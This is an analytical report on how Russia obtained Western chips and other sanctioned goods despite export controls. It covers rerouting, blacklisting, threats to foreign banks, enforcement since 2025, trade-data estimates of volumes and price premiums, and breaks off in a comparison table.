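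In December 2023, Finnish Customs said it was investigating two companies, both reportedly run by the same person, over at least 30 shipments worth more than €3 million. Meduza's *Finnish authorities launch investigation into companies suspected of supplying drones to Russia* reports that the goods included about 3,500 drones and over €600,000 of microcontrollers and other semiconductor components. Investigators suspected that one company bought the goods and the other shipped them with papers showing that they would only cross Russia on the way to other countries. They also believed that someone in Russia was directing the operation. These suspicions had not been tested in court.

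Agu's sales to Mistral in six months were worth nearly thirty times as much as the chips in the Finnish case. Commercial traders therefore probably supply most of the volume, while smugglers and intelligence officers matter most for parts that ordinary traders cannot get or for buyers that need secrecy. Kossek and Stewart see the FSB's involvement as a sign that the controls made procurement harder, since Russia had to use state resources for it. This is reasonable, although Russian intelligence would probably have sought some of these goods anyway.

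### Why one study finds little rerouting

These investigations describe rerouting, in which goods made in coalition countries or by their companies travel to Russia through another country. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), a statistical study for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, instead found mostly substitution by other suppliers. It used annual United Nations trade data from 2019 to 2024, broken down by six-digit customs code.

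Ito first examined direct trade, comparing the change in EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia after 2022 with the changes for other goods and other destinations. Ito found that the embargo cut EU exports of all sanctioned goods to Russia by 73%, and of high-priority goods by 93%.

Over the same period, other countries sold Russia more. Ito's estimates imply that China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia were about 74% higher than they would otherwise have been. Turkey's were about four times what they would otherwise have been and India's nearly five times, though both started much lower than China's. Across all sanctioned goods, the increases from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of the fall in EU exports to Russia in 2022, and nearly all of the further fall in 2023.

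These increases could have been European goods passing through. To test this, Ito matched each country's imports of a product from the EU with its exports of the same product to Russia. If traders were forwarding European goods, the two should rise together. In most estimates, a 1% rise in a country's imports from the EU went with a rise of only 0.02% to 0.03% in its exports to Russia. The link was strongest for high-priority goods through India, at 0.09%, and Turkey, at 0.08%. Ito concluded that Russia had mainly found other suppliers, and that evidence of re-exports from the EU was limited.

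Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counts as Western. If a factory in China makes a chip for Texas Instruments and a local trader sells it to Moscow, Bilousova and colleagues count it as a coalition product because Texas Instruments is American. In Ito's data, it is a Chinese export that never passed through the EU, so it looks like substitution. The Hong Kong traders that ICIJ describes similarly sold European-brand goods from factories in Asia and North Africa.

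The studies also cover different goods and places. Ito's full list covers about a fifth of the products in the EU's detailed customs classification, and chips are a small part of the list. The matching test includes mainland China, India, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, but not Hong Kong or the UAE, where many of the traders are.

Even for European goods, the matching test could miss some rerouting, because a trader can sell from existing stock without importing more. If goods go straight to Russia on false transit papers, as Finnish Customs suspected, they never appear in the third country's statistics. Ito acknowledges that six-digit trade data cannot fully separate re-exports from local products.

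The brand evidence for chips favours rerouting. Kossek and Stewart found that Chinese companies' chips made up less than 10% of Russia's Tier 1 imports after the invasion. Four American brands still accounted for 60.6% in 2022 and 40.5% in 2023, although more of the 2023 records lacked a brand. Ito's result is more informative about the much wider range of sanctioned goods. It also shows that checks at European borders would catch only part of the trade.

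### Testing Carnegie's explanation

Feldstein and Brauer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, give three reasons for Russia's resilience to the controls: its weapons use ordinary chips, it exploits global supply chains, and many governments are unwilling to cut ties with Moscow. They regard these as lasting features of the world economy and think better enforcement can only partly overcome them.

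Ordinary chips are widely available, but the point about them is overstated in other ways. Feldstein and Brauer write that such chips are rarely subject to export restrictions. That was out of date for Russia by March 2024, because the US had extended its country-wide rule to every type of integrated circuit a year earlier. Russia also bought chips that were not ordinary. Nikkei found Intel chips that cost more than $10,000 each, the price of a high-end server processor. Common chips are not always easy to replace, either. Russia mostly did not switch from American microcontrollers to Chinese brands, even though they would have been less trouble to buy, perhaps because engineers would have had to redesign circuit boards and rewrite software. Common chips are easy to smuggle, but Russia's continued preference for particular Western parts gives the coalition some leverage.

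The evidence for the role of global supply chains is much stronger. New trading companies can enter the market easily. Agu was the largest single seller of high-priority goods to Russia in the first ten months of 2023, less than two years after it opened, according to data from Bilousova and colleagues. But it accounted for less than 2% of the total, so shutting it down would have removed little of the supply. Still, some of the weakness in the controls was a matter of choice. After the Bureau of Industry and Security gave AMD customs data in early 2024, the company ran a special report in its risk-screening software, which it could have done earlier, and found 11 more firms that might be diverting its chips.

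Governments' attitudes also matter, some more than others. Feldstein and Brauer focus much of their attention on middle powers such as the UAE, but mainland China and Hong Kong shipped about three-quarters of the high-priority goods in 2023, against about 5% each for Turkey and the UAE. Middle powers can also change course. Feldstein and Brauer describe how American officials pressed G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. A government's support for the controls does not always stop its companies from selling. One Russian firm imported more than $20 million of computer-controlled machine tools from Taiwan in 63 shipments, some directly to Moscow. Taiwan belongs to the coalition, so profit and weak enforcement explain those sales better than diplomatic hedging does.

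## How governments tried to close the routes, and what happened

By 2023 the coalition's bans covered nearly every chip, and the remaining problem was enforcing them on people outside the coalition. Governments blacklisted traders, threatened banks, required new clauses in sales contracts and pressed chipmakers to watch their customers.

### Blacklisting traders and importers

Governments used blacklisting more than any other tool. By January 2025 the US State and Treasury departments had sanctioned over 6,000 people and organisations under their Russia programmes, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Commerce Department had put more than 900 foreign entities that supported Russia's military on its Entity List by the end of 2024.

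The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* provides a rough test of how sanctions affect Russian buyers. The institute reviewed more than 295,000 records of Tier 1 shipments, worth about $1.5 billion, from Chinese companies to Russia between May 2022 and December 2023, and looked closely at the 50 largest importers. The United States or Ukraine had sanctioned 15 of them, six only after the period the records cover. Of the other nine, seven kept buying after they were sanctioned and two stopped.

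The seven firms bought more than $35 million of chips after they were listed. One, SMT-AILOGIK, did over $5 million of business between June and October 2023, although the United States had sanctioned it in May. The study does not compare each firm's purchases before and after listing, so the listings may have slowed the seven down. The two that stopped may also have kept buying under other names. Still, the result is about what one would expect, because a Moscow importer that buys from a Chinese trader has little to lose in America. A listing hurts the importer only if it scares the trader away.

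Traders outside Russia have more to lose, but they are easy to replace. Some of the former officials and economists whom GAO interviewed said that when Washington sanctions one company, others step in. None of these studies measured how long this takes, but the rise of the Hong Kong trader Agu suggests that a newcomer can grow quickly. Governments act more slowly, and the six importers that Washington did not target until 2024 had by then bought more than $65 million of Tier 1 chips.

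### The threat to foreign banks

President Biden's Executive Order 14114, signed in December 2023, targeted foreign banks because a bank, unlike a trading company, cannot close and reopen under another name within days. The order let the US Treasury penalise a foreign bank for handling significant transactions for anyone sanctioned for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. It also covered any service, direct or indirect, involving Russia's military-industrial base. The usual penalty is to restrict or close the bank's accounts at American banks, without which it can hardly handle dollar payments.

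These penalties are secondary sanctions, because they fall on a foreign party for doing business with a sanctioned one. A bank can be penalized even if it broke no law of its own country and did not know the payment was for microchips. Banks often would not know this. GAO points out that they see the payment rather than the goods, and that they understand sanctions better than export controls. A cautious bank therefore has reason to refuse a whole class of Russian business, including lawful trade.

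### India in 2024

The clearest apparent success is in India's exports to Russia of Tier 3.A goods, such as transistors and navigation equipment. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, follows these exports monthly, using figures reported by Russia's trading partners.

| Period | Tier 3.A exports from India to Russia | US action |
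|---|---|---|
| Average month of 2023 | About $1–10 million | Executive Order 14114 in December |
| June 2024 | $69 million | |
| July 2024 | | Reported Treasury letter to Indian banks |
| August 2024 | $137 million | |
| September 2024 | $7 million | |

In August, India sold Russia more of these goods than any country except China. In July, Wally Adeyemo, then US deputy Treasury secretary, had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a thinly veiled threat against banks that handled such sales. Risinger and colleagues cite the collapse in India's sales as an example of what secondary sanctions can do, and attribute a smaller part of it to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade.

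The order of events fits this reading only loosely. The boom began after the executive order, so the general threat had not deterred the Indian sellers or their banks. Exports then peaked in the month after the letter. Goods already ordered and paid for could explain that delay, and a fall of 95% in one month looks more like banks cutting off the trade than like a drop in demand. But a few large orders that happened to end in August would produce the same pattern. Sellers who had just received a warning also had a reason to hide their later shipments, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

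Malaysia's exports of Tier 3.B goods, mostly mechanical parts and optics, also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. The shared peak is some evidence of a common cause, most obviously the threat to banks. Central Asian states received similar warnings and reportedly changed their behaviour too, but Kazakhstan stopped publishing the relevant figures after February 2024, so this cannot be checked in its trade data.

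Closing one route also does not necessarily reduce the total. Thailand's reported exports of high-priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, five months after India's collapse, and then its figures stop as well. That record was well short of India's peak, so Thailand did not replace all the lost trade. A specific warning to a country's banks can probably shut down a new and conspicuous trade within a couple of months. The episode is weaker evidence about chips themselves, which Russia bought mainly through Hong Kong and China.

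### Why the same threat did less to China

China's share of Russia's high-priority imports climbed through 2023 to about 75% and has stayed near that level, according to Risinger and colleagues. Total imports could still have fallen while the share held steady, and the share doesn't measure how many payments Chinese banks refused or how often an importer had to find another bank. The order may therefore have caused more trouble in China than this figure suggests, but it did not close the route. The tracker data don't show why, and several explanations are plausible.

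People whom GAO interviewed said that Russia had reduced its reliance on the dollar partly by developing other payment platforms with China. A small Chinese bank that settles in yuan and has no accounts in New York would lose little if it were barred from holding them. Large Chinese banks would lose a great deal, but they can leave the Russian business to the small ones. India's banks could in principle have divided the work the same way, but they had far less Russian trade to make it worthwhile.

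China had also significantly increased its support for Russia's defence industry since the early days of the invasion, according to GAO, so its government was less likely than India's to tell banks to heed the US government.

I think an important part of the explanation is that the American threat was less believable. Both sides know that cutting a major Chinese bank off from the dollar would disrupt trade the United States depends on. In 2025, one of the experts in the GAO review still thought Washington could use more secondary sanctions against goods reaching Russia from China, which suggests it had been holding back. Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* records that it held back again that autumn, when the White House suspended the Affiliates Rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms after President Trump met President Xi.

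### The EU's contract clause and its power over whole countries

The EU has no equivalent of the American rules on foreign-made goods, so it put obligations on its own exporters. Since March 2024, European companies selling high-priority goods to buyers outside a list of partner countries have had to include a contract clause banning re-export to Russia. The contract must provide adequate remedies if the buyer breaks the ban, and exporters must report any breach they learn of to their national authority.

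The clause requires a European seller to raise the subject of resale to Russia and gives it grounds to cut off a customer. But it binds only the first buyer. If a distributor in Istanbul sells to a second firm, which sells to Moscow, the European company has to discover this and then pursue the distributor, perhaps in a Turkish court. The clause also doesn't cover goods that no European company sold. Most of the trade never passes through Europe, so even perfect compliance would have removed only a modest part of the supply, and the effect would be hard to see in trade statistics.

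In June 2023 the EU gave itself the blunter power to ban sales of chosen goods to a whole third country if that country kept passing them to Russia. Member states described it as a last resort. Traders cannot evade a ban on a country by founding a new company there, but the ban also hurts honest buyers and strains relations with a government that the EU is usually courting for other reasons. The European Commission did not ask to use the power until February 2026, when its proposal for a twentieth sanctions package included a ban on sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to places with a high risk of re-export. Such a measure suits a small economy whose imports have soared, but nobody has seriously suggested it for China, where it would matter most.

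### Pressure on chipmakers and distributors

Washington mostly asked the chip industry to help. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies several kinds of letter. Some named suspect customers or raised "red flags", and others told the recipient that it needed a licence. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub reported that in July 2024 the Bureau also urged sellers of high-priority goods to check buyers against a list kept by the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative that uses trade data to name firms that have shipped such goods to Russia since 2023. This advice was useful and easy to follow, but it was not binding and came more than two years into the war.

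The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments and found that the industry had done too little with such help. All four blocked sales to suspect firms in 2024, but the subcommittee concluded that they could have found those firms sooner. None audited its own export controls sufficiently or checked every distributor's controls each year. Only AMD had answered outside tracing requests promptly. At the hearing that September, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, accused manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia, according to Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024).

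The Subcommittee's model was banks, which must by law look for money laundering even though money is easier to disguise than chips. The comparison only partly fits, because a bank can see both ends of many transactions, while a chipmaker usually can't see past its distributor. Banks also built their systems because regulators fined them heavily for not having any. Chipmakers had no such incentive, since American law does not require them to know every customer after the first sale. The Subcommittee's remedies, which included yearly audits of distributors and regular submission of compliance plans to the Bureau, were only recommendations to the companies. The Institute for Science and International Security wanted the government to go further and fine chip companies whose goods reach Russia, even inadvertently.

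In December 2024 the Subcommittee's second report called the Commerce Department's efforts to keep advanced chips from Russia and China "inadequate" and said they needed more money, according to Fortune (2024). Blumenthal (2024) wrote to the commerce secretary that the Bureau should not wait for more money but should "make full use of the enforcement powers" it already had. Six months later GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the Bureau had not assessed how many staff, or what kind, it would need in the long term, even though its workload was growing.

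### The Ukrainian lawsuits

Courts might make chipmakers pay where regulators would not. In December 2025, lawyers for five Ukrainians injured or killed in Russian missile and drone attacks filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The defendants had the cases moved to federal court within hours, and the five cases were combined into one, The Texas Lawbook reported.

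The legal journalist Curriden (2026) described the hearing that followed in May in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. The plaintiffs argued that the companies knew, or should have known, that their customers were supplying Russia, and had not taken ordinary care. Texas Instruments' lawyer replied that it was not enough to find its chips in Russian weapons generally, and that the victims had to show that the chips in the particular missiles came from these manufacturers and got there through misconduct. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law ruled out any claim under Texas law.

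Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He rejected Intel's argument that federal law displaced the claims but found that the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation, Curriden reported. The companies won clearly, but a victim with better evidence could still bring such a claim, at least in this court. That evidence is hard to get because connecting a chip in a wreck to a particular sale takes the maker's records, and Texas Instruments had left investigators' tracing requests unanswered. A company that does not trace its chips is therefore harder to sue over them, which gives companies a bad incentive not to trace them.

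### Whether the agencies could tell what worked

A GAO audit in 2023–25 found that none of the State, Treasury and Commerce departments had set measurable targets for its work on Russia. The auditors read nearly 300 press releases and sorted the stated aims into three broad groups: damaging Russia's economy, hindering its war effort and holding wrongdoers to account. Officials could describe their aims in conversation but had no document linking those aims to a result.

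The Commerce Department came closest to measuring the controls' effect. It estimated that in 2023 Russia imported $5 billion less in critical goods than it had probably sought, because the controls had raised its costs. That estimate depends on a guess about what Russia wanted to buy, and Commerce had not decided beforehand whether $5 billion would count as success. GAO suggested that an agency could aim for a specific percentage fall in Russia's imports of high-priority goods. Officials objected that trade data are patchy and that policy changes. Both points are true, but an agency can revise its target when the data or the policy changes.

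Commerce and Treasury accepted the recommendation to set targets, and State accepted it in part. But by May 2025, the State Department office that had analysed the effectiveness of the export controls had stopped doing so for lack of resources.

### Enforcement since January 2025

The American rules have stayed in force through the change of government and the talks between Washington and Moscow, but enforcement has weakened. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, which had charged more than 100 people with breaking the sanctions or export controls on Russia, or with related crimes.

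Fines for exports to Russia have been small since then. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian Geran-4 drone* (2026), citing a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026. Two of the six cases also involved China. Over the same period, the Bureau fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for exports to China, about 45 times that total. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the Bureau can be stricter overall and still do little about Russia. Fines are an imperfect measure of enforcement, since cases take years and the largest fines go to whoever sold the most, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain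 fully.

The Bureau also paused its blacklisting. It added 143 entities to its Entity List in 2025, for all countries and reasons, and none in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The next additions came on 25 November 2026, when it listed seven companies accused of diverting advanced computing chips. A year without additions is a long time because the list's targets reopen under new names.

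The EU has continued to add sanctions, adopting its twentieth package in April 2026 and its twenty-first in July. The July package dealt mainly with oil, gas and finance. It restricted 94 Russian financial institutions and 18 companies accused of helping Russians evade financial restrictions through cryptocurrency, including the exchange HTX, according to *Sanctions restrictions in the energy sector* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. Those measures could also make it harder to pay for smuggled chips. A week earlier, the EU had sanctioned five companies in the ABS Electro group, which makes electronic components for Russian drones. Greece held up the July package until it won an exemption for shipping Russian gas, and the EU is now considering smaller, separate measures so that one government's objection cannot delay them all.

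Congress has proposed tougher measures than the administration. In the summer of 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would allow tariffs of up to 100% on countries that buy large amounts of Russian energy, and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill mainly targets Russia's income. It might leave Moscow with less money for chips, but it would not stop traders in Hong Kong from selling them.

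## How much got through and at what price

Judging how well the controls were enforced requires knowing how many restricted goods still reached Russia. That number is hard to find because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion. Analysts rely on two substitutes, and for chips, one shows imports rising while the other shows them falling.

### Mirror data and customs records

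Mirror data estimate a country's imports from what its trading partners report exporting to it. If Germany reports selling $10 million of bearings to Russia in May, the analyst counts $10 million of Russian bearing imports. Most countries send their figures to Comtrade, a United Nations database that sorts goods by six-digit customs code. The *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, adds up reports from 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade. The 38 do not include Hong Kong or the UAE, however, so the tracker would miss much of the chip trade.

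Russian customs officers still record individual shipments, and some of their records reach foreign researchers through data firms and other unofficial channels. Nikkei's investigation of chip sales used records from Export Genius, an Indian research firm, according to Re: Russia's *26.04.23 Sanctions Review* (2023). An entry can give the buyer, seller, product, weight, value, country of shipment and country of manufacture, far more detail than mirror data offer. Besides the gap in customs-union trade, the datasets available to researchers are no longer complete after 2023, Risinger and colleagues write.

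Kossek and Stewart compared the two sources for Tier 1 chips.

| Period | Mirror data | Russian customs records |
|---|---|---|
| Usual month before the invasion | $80–100 million | $50–150 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | Two to three times lower than before | Almost $300 million in December 2022, about $200 million a month in early to mid-2023, close to $300 million in December 2023 |

The value of Russia's chip imports fell by between half and two-thirds according to mirror data (the exports its trading partners reported), but customs records show that Russia was soon spending about twice as much on chips as before the war.

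Part of the gap comes from how goods are valued. Exporters usually report a good's value when it leaves, while importers add freight and insurance. This should make a difference of only a few per cent for chips, which are light and expensive. Missing data from some countries explains a little more. The UAE publishes no trade figures by product, but only about 5% of Russia's priority goods came from there in 2023.

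Misreporting probably explains most of the rest. A trader who tells Hong Kong customs that a box of processors is going to Moscow creates evidence that Washington can use to blacklist the trader. The trader can avoid this by declaring another destination or a harmless product code. The Russian importer has much less to hide, because the import is legal in Russia. A preliminary comparison by Risinger and colleagues fits this explanation. They found that exporters underreport priority goods by much more than freight could account for, and that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the difference.

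The customs records could also be wrong, since they come from a government at war and outsiders cannot audit them. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, checked them against other sources and found that they closely follow the mirror data for Russia's imports as a whole. This makes wholesale forgery unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the chip figures are accurate. Russia imported about $20 billion of goods a month in 2023, so a gap of $150 million or more in Tier 1 goods would hardly show in the total.

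For chips up to the end of 2023, the customs records probably give a better estimate than the mirror data, which are closer to a minimum. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) paper *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026) compared official export figures for priority goods in general with individual import transactions, and likewise concluded that the official figures may be too low.

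### Stockpiling before the invasion

Both kinds of data show a rush of buying in late 2021. In the mirror data, Tier 1 imports passed $160 million in December, compared with the usual $80–100 million. The Netherlands, then Russia's main source of these chips, accounted for more than half of the increase. Its sales rose from about $20 million a month to $63 million, according to Risinger and colleagues. These figures are more trustworthy than later ones because the broad controls did not yet exist and sellers had little reason to hide anything.

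The rush went well beyond chips. Using customs records, Bilousova and colleagues found that imports of priority goods averaged $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021, compared with $1.04 billion a month over the whole period from January 2021 to February 2022. They think Russia was preparing for war and expected export controls. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found the same spike in goods that governments later restricted and interpreted it the same way in *Working Around Sanctions*, a study from the French research institute CEPII. But buyers in many countries also ordered ahead during the worldwide chip shortage of 2021, so some of the extra chips may have had nothing to do with the war.

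Bilousova and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the stockpile. Russia imported about $0.88 billion of priority goods a month before the invasion, excluding the last quarter of 2021. Imports in that quarter exceeded this rate by a total of about $2.1 billion, or a little under two and a half months of normal supply. Extra chip imports in December 2021 were worth less than one month's normal chip imports. Stocks of this size could have carried factories through much of the disruption in spring 2022 but could not have sustained years of missile production.

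The rush also inflates any baseline that includes late 2021, which makes the drop after the invasion look larger than it was.

### Priority goods as a whole

In January 2024 Bilousova and colleagues reported that the controls had worked briefly. Russia's imports of priority goods fell by 45.5% between March and July 2022, to $565 million a month. They recovered to $1.04 billion a month from August to December and averaged $932 million in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-invasion level. If the baseline excludes the quarter of stockpiling, 2023 imports were about 5% higher than before the war. Imports of a wider set of goods that the researchers considered critical to the arms industry, including car parts, were still down by 28.8%.

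Risinger and colleagues wrote in KSE's quarterly tracker in July 2026 that Russia's imports of priority goods had been down by more than half in value for an extended period and had not returned to pre-war levels. Two years earlier, KSE had found a fall of only 10%.

The main difference is that the 2024 study used customs records, while the trackers use mirror data because the customs records are incomplete after 2023. The list of goods also grew from 45 codes to 50. In the April edition, Risinger and colleagues said that their method "systematically undercounts" trade that gets around the controls. The fall of more than half is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

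Imports could really have fallen further after 2023, when the United States began threatening foreign banks. If so, each of KSE's two findings could be right for the period it covers. But the threat also gave traders another reason to disguise their shipments, and a sale that a bank stopped looks the same in mirror data as one that a trader hid.

The CEPII study's result is closer to KSE's earlier one. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared quantities in 2021 and 2023, using a commercial database that includes Russian import declarations. For 73% of the products on the priority list, countries outside the coalition fully made up for the fall in supply from sanctioning countries. Each customs code has equal weight in this figure, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as all processors. The figure also doesn't measure whether the replacements were as good as the originals.

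The studies agree much more closely on who supplies Russia. According to Risinger and colleagues, mainland China's share of priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%, and higher in some months. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) puts China's share of all Russian imports at close to 60%. China's share of priority goods is therefore high, but not far above its share of imports overall.

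China's share of Russia's imported parts for radio, radar and display equipment rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025, even though the value of its sales fell by more than half, because other suppliers' sales fell faster. By 2023, by contrast, Chinese firms had replaced nearly all of the coalition's sales of power converters. Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts were the only tier in which imports grew.

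Before the war Russia bought most of its Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, with smaller amounts from Czechia, Hong Kong, Germany, South Korea and China. Hong Kong is now the largest supplier. Mainland China did not take over the trade in processors or in the category for other integrated circuits. Risinger and colleagues note that Hong Kong's reported sales hardly replace what the Dutch alone used to send. In the July tracker they suggest that coalition chips may still make up most of the supply, passing through Hong Kong. The brand names in the customs records are consistent with this. Miller writes that over 80% of the chips Russia has bought since the start of the war came directly from China, but this figure probably counts Hong Kong as part of China.

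### Separating the bans from the war

Comparing imports before and after February 2022 mixes the effect of the export bans with other effects of the war, such as harder shipping and Western companies leaving by choice. Egorov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the bans using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in banned trade with the change in similar trade that wasn't banned.

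Suppose Russia's quarterly imports of a banned German pump fall from $100,000 to $40,000, while imports of a similar pump that is still legal fall from $100,000 to $80,000. Without the ban, the war would still have cut imports of the banned pump to roughly $80,000. The ban accounts for the drop from $80,000 to $40,000, which is 50% rather than the full 60%.

The economists applied this idea to Russian customs records from 2019 to 2023. They compiled the bans of 35 countries and found about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country, with 50 different starting dates. Coalition members banned different goods, so the same product was often illegal from one country and legal from another. In simplified form, their equation is:

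ln(imports) = θ × (banned trade after the invasion) + adjustments

The effect of the ban, θ, is what remains after adjusting for anything that affected a product from every country in a given quarter, such as a surge in military demand, and anything that affected all goods from one country, such as a boycott. The estimate of θ was −0.802, which means banned trade was about 55% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^(−0.802) ≈ 0.45). The reduction reached 72% by the last quarter of 2023.

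The method requires banned and legal trade to have followed the same path before the bans, which they did from 2019 to 2021. A second version, which looked at each product around the date of its own ban, gave a fall of 59%. The size of the estimated fall depends on how one treats trade that stopped completely. If the calculation leaves out quarters with no imports, it is 34%.

These figures cover only direct trade from countries that imposed bans. Over the same period, imports of the banned products from China, Turkey and other countries friendly to Russia rose by 138% relative to other trade. The customs records, which name the country of manufacture, show that nearly all of the increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in sanctioning countries. Ito's trade statistics pointed mostly to substitution instead.

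Egorov and colleagues estimated the net effect by adding up Russia's imports of each product from all countries, then comparing products that at least one country had banned with products that none had. Total imports of banned products fell by 27%, so third countries had made up for about half of the direct loss. The fall was slightly larger in mirror data.

The controls also hurt Russian companies. The economists matched the customs records with the accounts of more than two million firms and identified the 2.5% that had imported an item before the war that was later banned. These firms' revenue fell by about 14% compared with similar firms, and by nearly 18% in science and technology. It had not recovered by the end of 2023. The affected firms also spent less on labour and materials, so the fall reflects lower output and not just lower prices. Competitors did not make up for the lost sales.

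Firms that had held military contracts did about as badly as the rest. This is some evidence that the controls degraded Russia's arms industry, but it may leave out the most important factories because Russian law lets companies withhold accounts that might contain state secrets.

Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had linked to weapons production. If anything, the value of these imports rose relative to other goods. They suggest that demand for these parts rose sharply and that the Russian state gave priority to getting them. A government that can get only some of what it wants will buy missile parts first, leaving other buyers with the shortage. The average of 27% is therefore a poor estimate of what arms factories lost.

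The customs data end in December 2023, when President Biden signed the order threatening foreign banks. The study cannot show whether that threat reduced imports, whether Russian firms later found better suppliers, or what happened when American enforcement weakened in 2025.

### Measuring the price

A price premium is how much more Russia pays for a good than other buyers do:

Premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay − 1) × 100%

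If Russia pays $30 for a part that others buy for $20, the premium is 50%. News reports often confuse this premium with a price rise, which compares what Russia pays now with what it paid before.

The dollar value of exports to Russia can rise even as Russia receives fewer goods. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. The unit price therefore about doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

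The premium can be less than 100% even though the price doubled. If Russia paid the same as everyone else in 2021 and other customers' prices have since risen by 10%, the premium is 2.02 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 84%. Russia might also have switched to better or more specialised bearings, which would raise the average price without anyone overcharging it.

*From sanctions to price surges*, by the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2025), compares the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, using other countries' records of their exports to Russia. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* puts the number of exporting countries at 14. Korhonen and Simola also looked at China and Turkey separately. The median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of such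 goods from other countries rose by 9%, Ma reports. Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25–55% relative to Turkey's other exports.

Korhonen and Simola conclude that the sanctions have limited Russia's access to these goods. Higher prices alone don't prove that, since a buyer can pay more and still get everything it wants. The data on bearings are better evidence because the quantity fell too.

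Emlinger and Lefebvre compared what Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same exporter, before and after the invasion. On average, Russia's import prices rose 13% more than other buyers'. For priority goods from countries outside the coalition, the figure was 122%. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise mainly to larger profit margins, because the remaining suppliers faced less competition after Western firms left.

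Emlinger and Lefebvre's explanation may need adjusting for priority goods. Prices declared by exporters rose by only about 45% for these goods. The rest of the 122% increase comes from a widening gap between what exporters and Russian importers declare, which Emlinger and Lefebvre treat as transport and insurance. A 53% increase in that gap is hard to attribute to freight alone. Some of it could be the markup of a middleman who buys at the declared export price and resells to Russia for more, or exporters could be understating the value. In either case, export statistics would miss part of what Russia pays.

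Egorov and colleagues, however, found no relative increase in the price per kilogram of sanctioned products. The CEPII study suggests why. Before the invasion, goods from sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than the same type of product from elsewhere. Russia's switch to cheaper suppliers could therefore have offset those suppliers' later price increases in the average. Russia would be paying about the same per kilogram for worse goods, which would later break down and take up engineers' time.

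### Two premiums from the same tracker

KSE's July 2026 tracker has the only figures here that are premiums in the strict sense. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia paid a premium of about 300% on priority goods from China in 2025, or four times what others paid. Its premium on priority goods from all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. These figures seem to contradict each other, because China sells Russia most of its priority goods.

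The 300% figure compares the price Chinese firms charge Russia with the price they charge other foreign customers, while the lower figure compares the prices Russia pays for all its purchases with average world prices. Suppose Chinese firms sell a connector to most foreign customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, a premium of 300%. If buyers around the world pay $3 on average, because many choose more expensive German or Japanese connectors, Russia's $4 is only 33% above the world price. Russia also paid its non-Chinese suppliers fairly low prices for some network equipment and electronic parts, which pulled the overall premium down.

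The 300% figure probably overstates how much the controls raised prices, because Russia already paid more than China's other customers in 2021, before most of the controls existed. It may have ordered smaller quantities or more expensive models. The premium then doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales took off, and kept growing along with Russia's dependence on China. That dependence is a plausible cause, but the researchers don't claim it is. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how extreme prices are treated and how prices are averaged across products. Their calculations for China stop in August 2025, and the overall premium appears to have declined recently.

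The machine tools tier is the clearest case of a seller using its market power. Before the war, Russia bought most of its machines from the coalition and paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. By 2025 the premium was near 300%, and Russia had almost no other suppliers. It still bought more machines than before, so in this case the controls raised the price without reducing the supply.

The only estimate specifically for chips comes from Miller, who analysed customs data with a researcher at C4ADS, a Washington research group. He wrote in 2024 that Russia was paying nearly twice as much for semiconductors as before the war.

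| Study | Goods | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Chips | Russia's price before and after the sanctions | Nearly doubled |
| Korhonen and Simola | Sanctioned goods from China | Median price in 2021 and 2024 | Up 87% |
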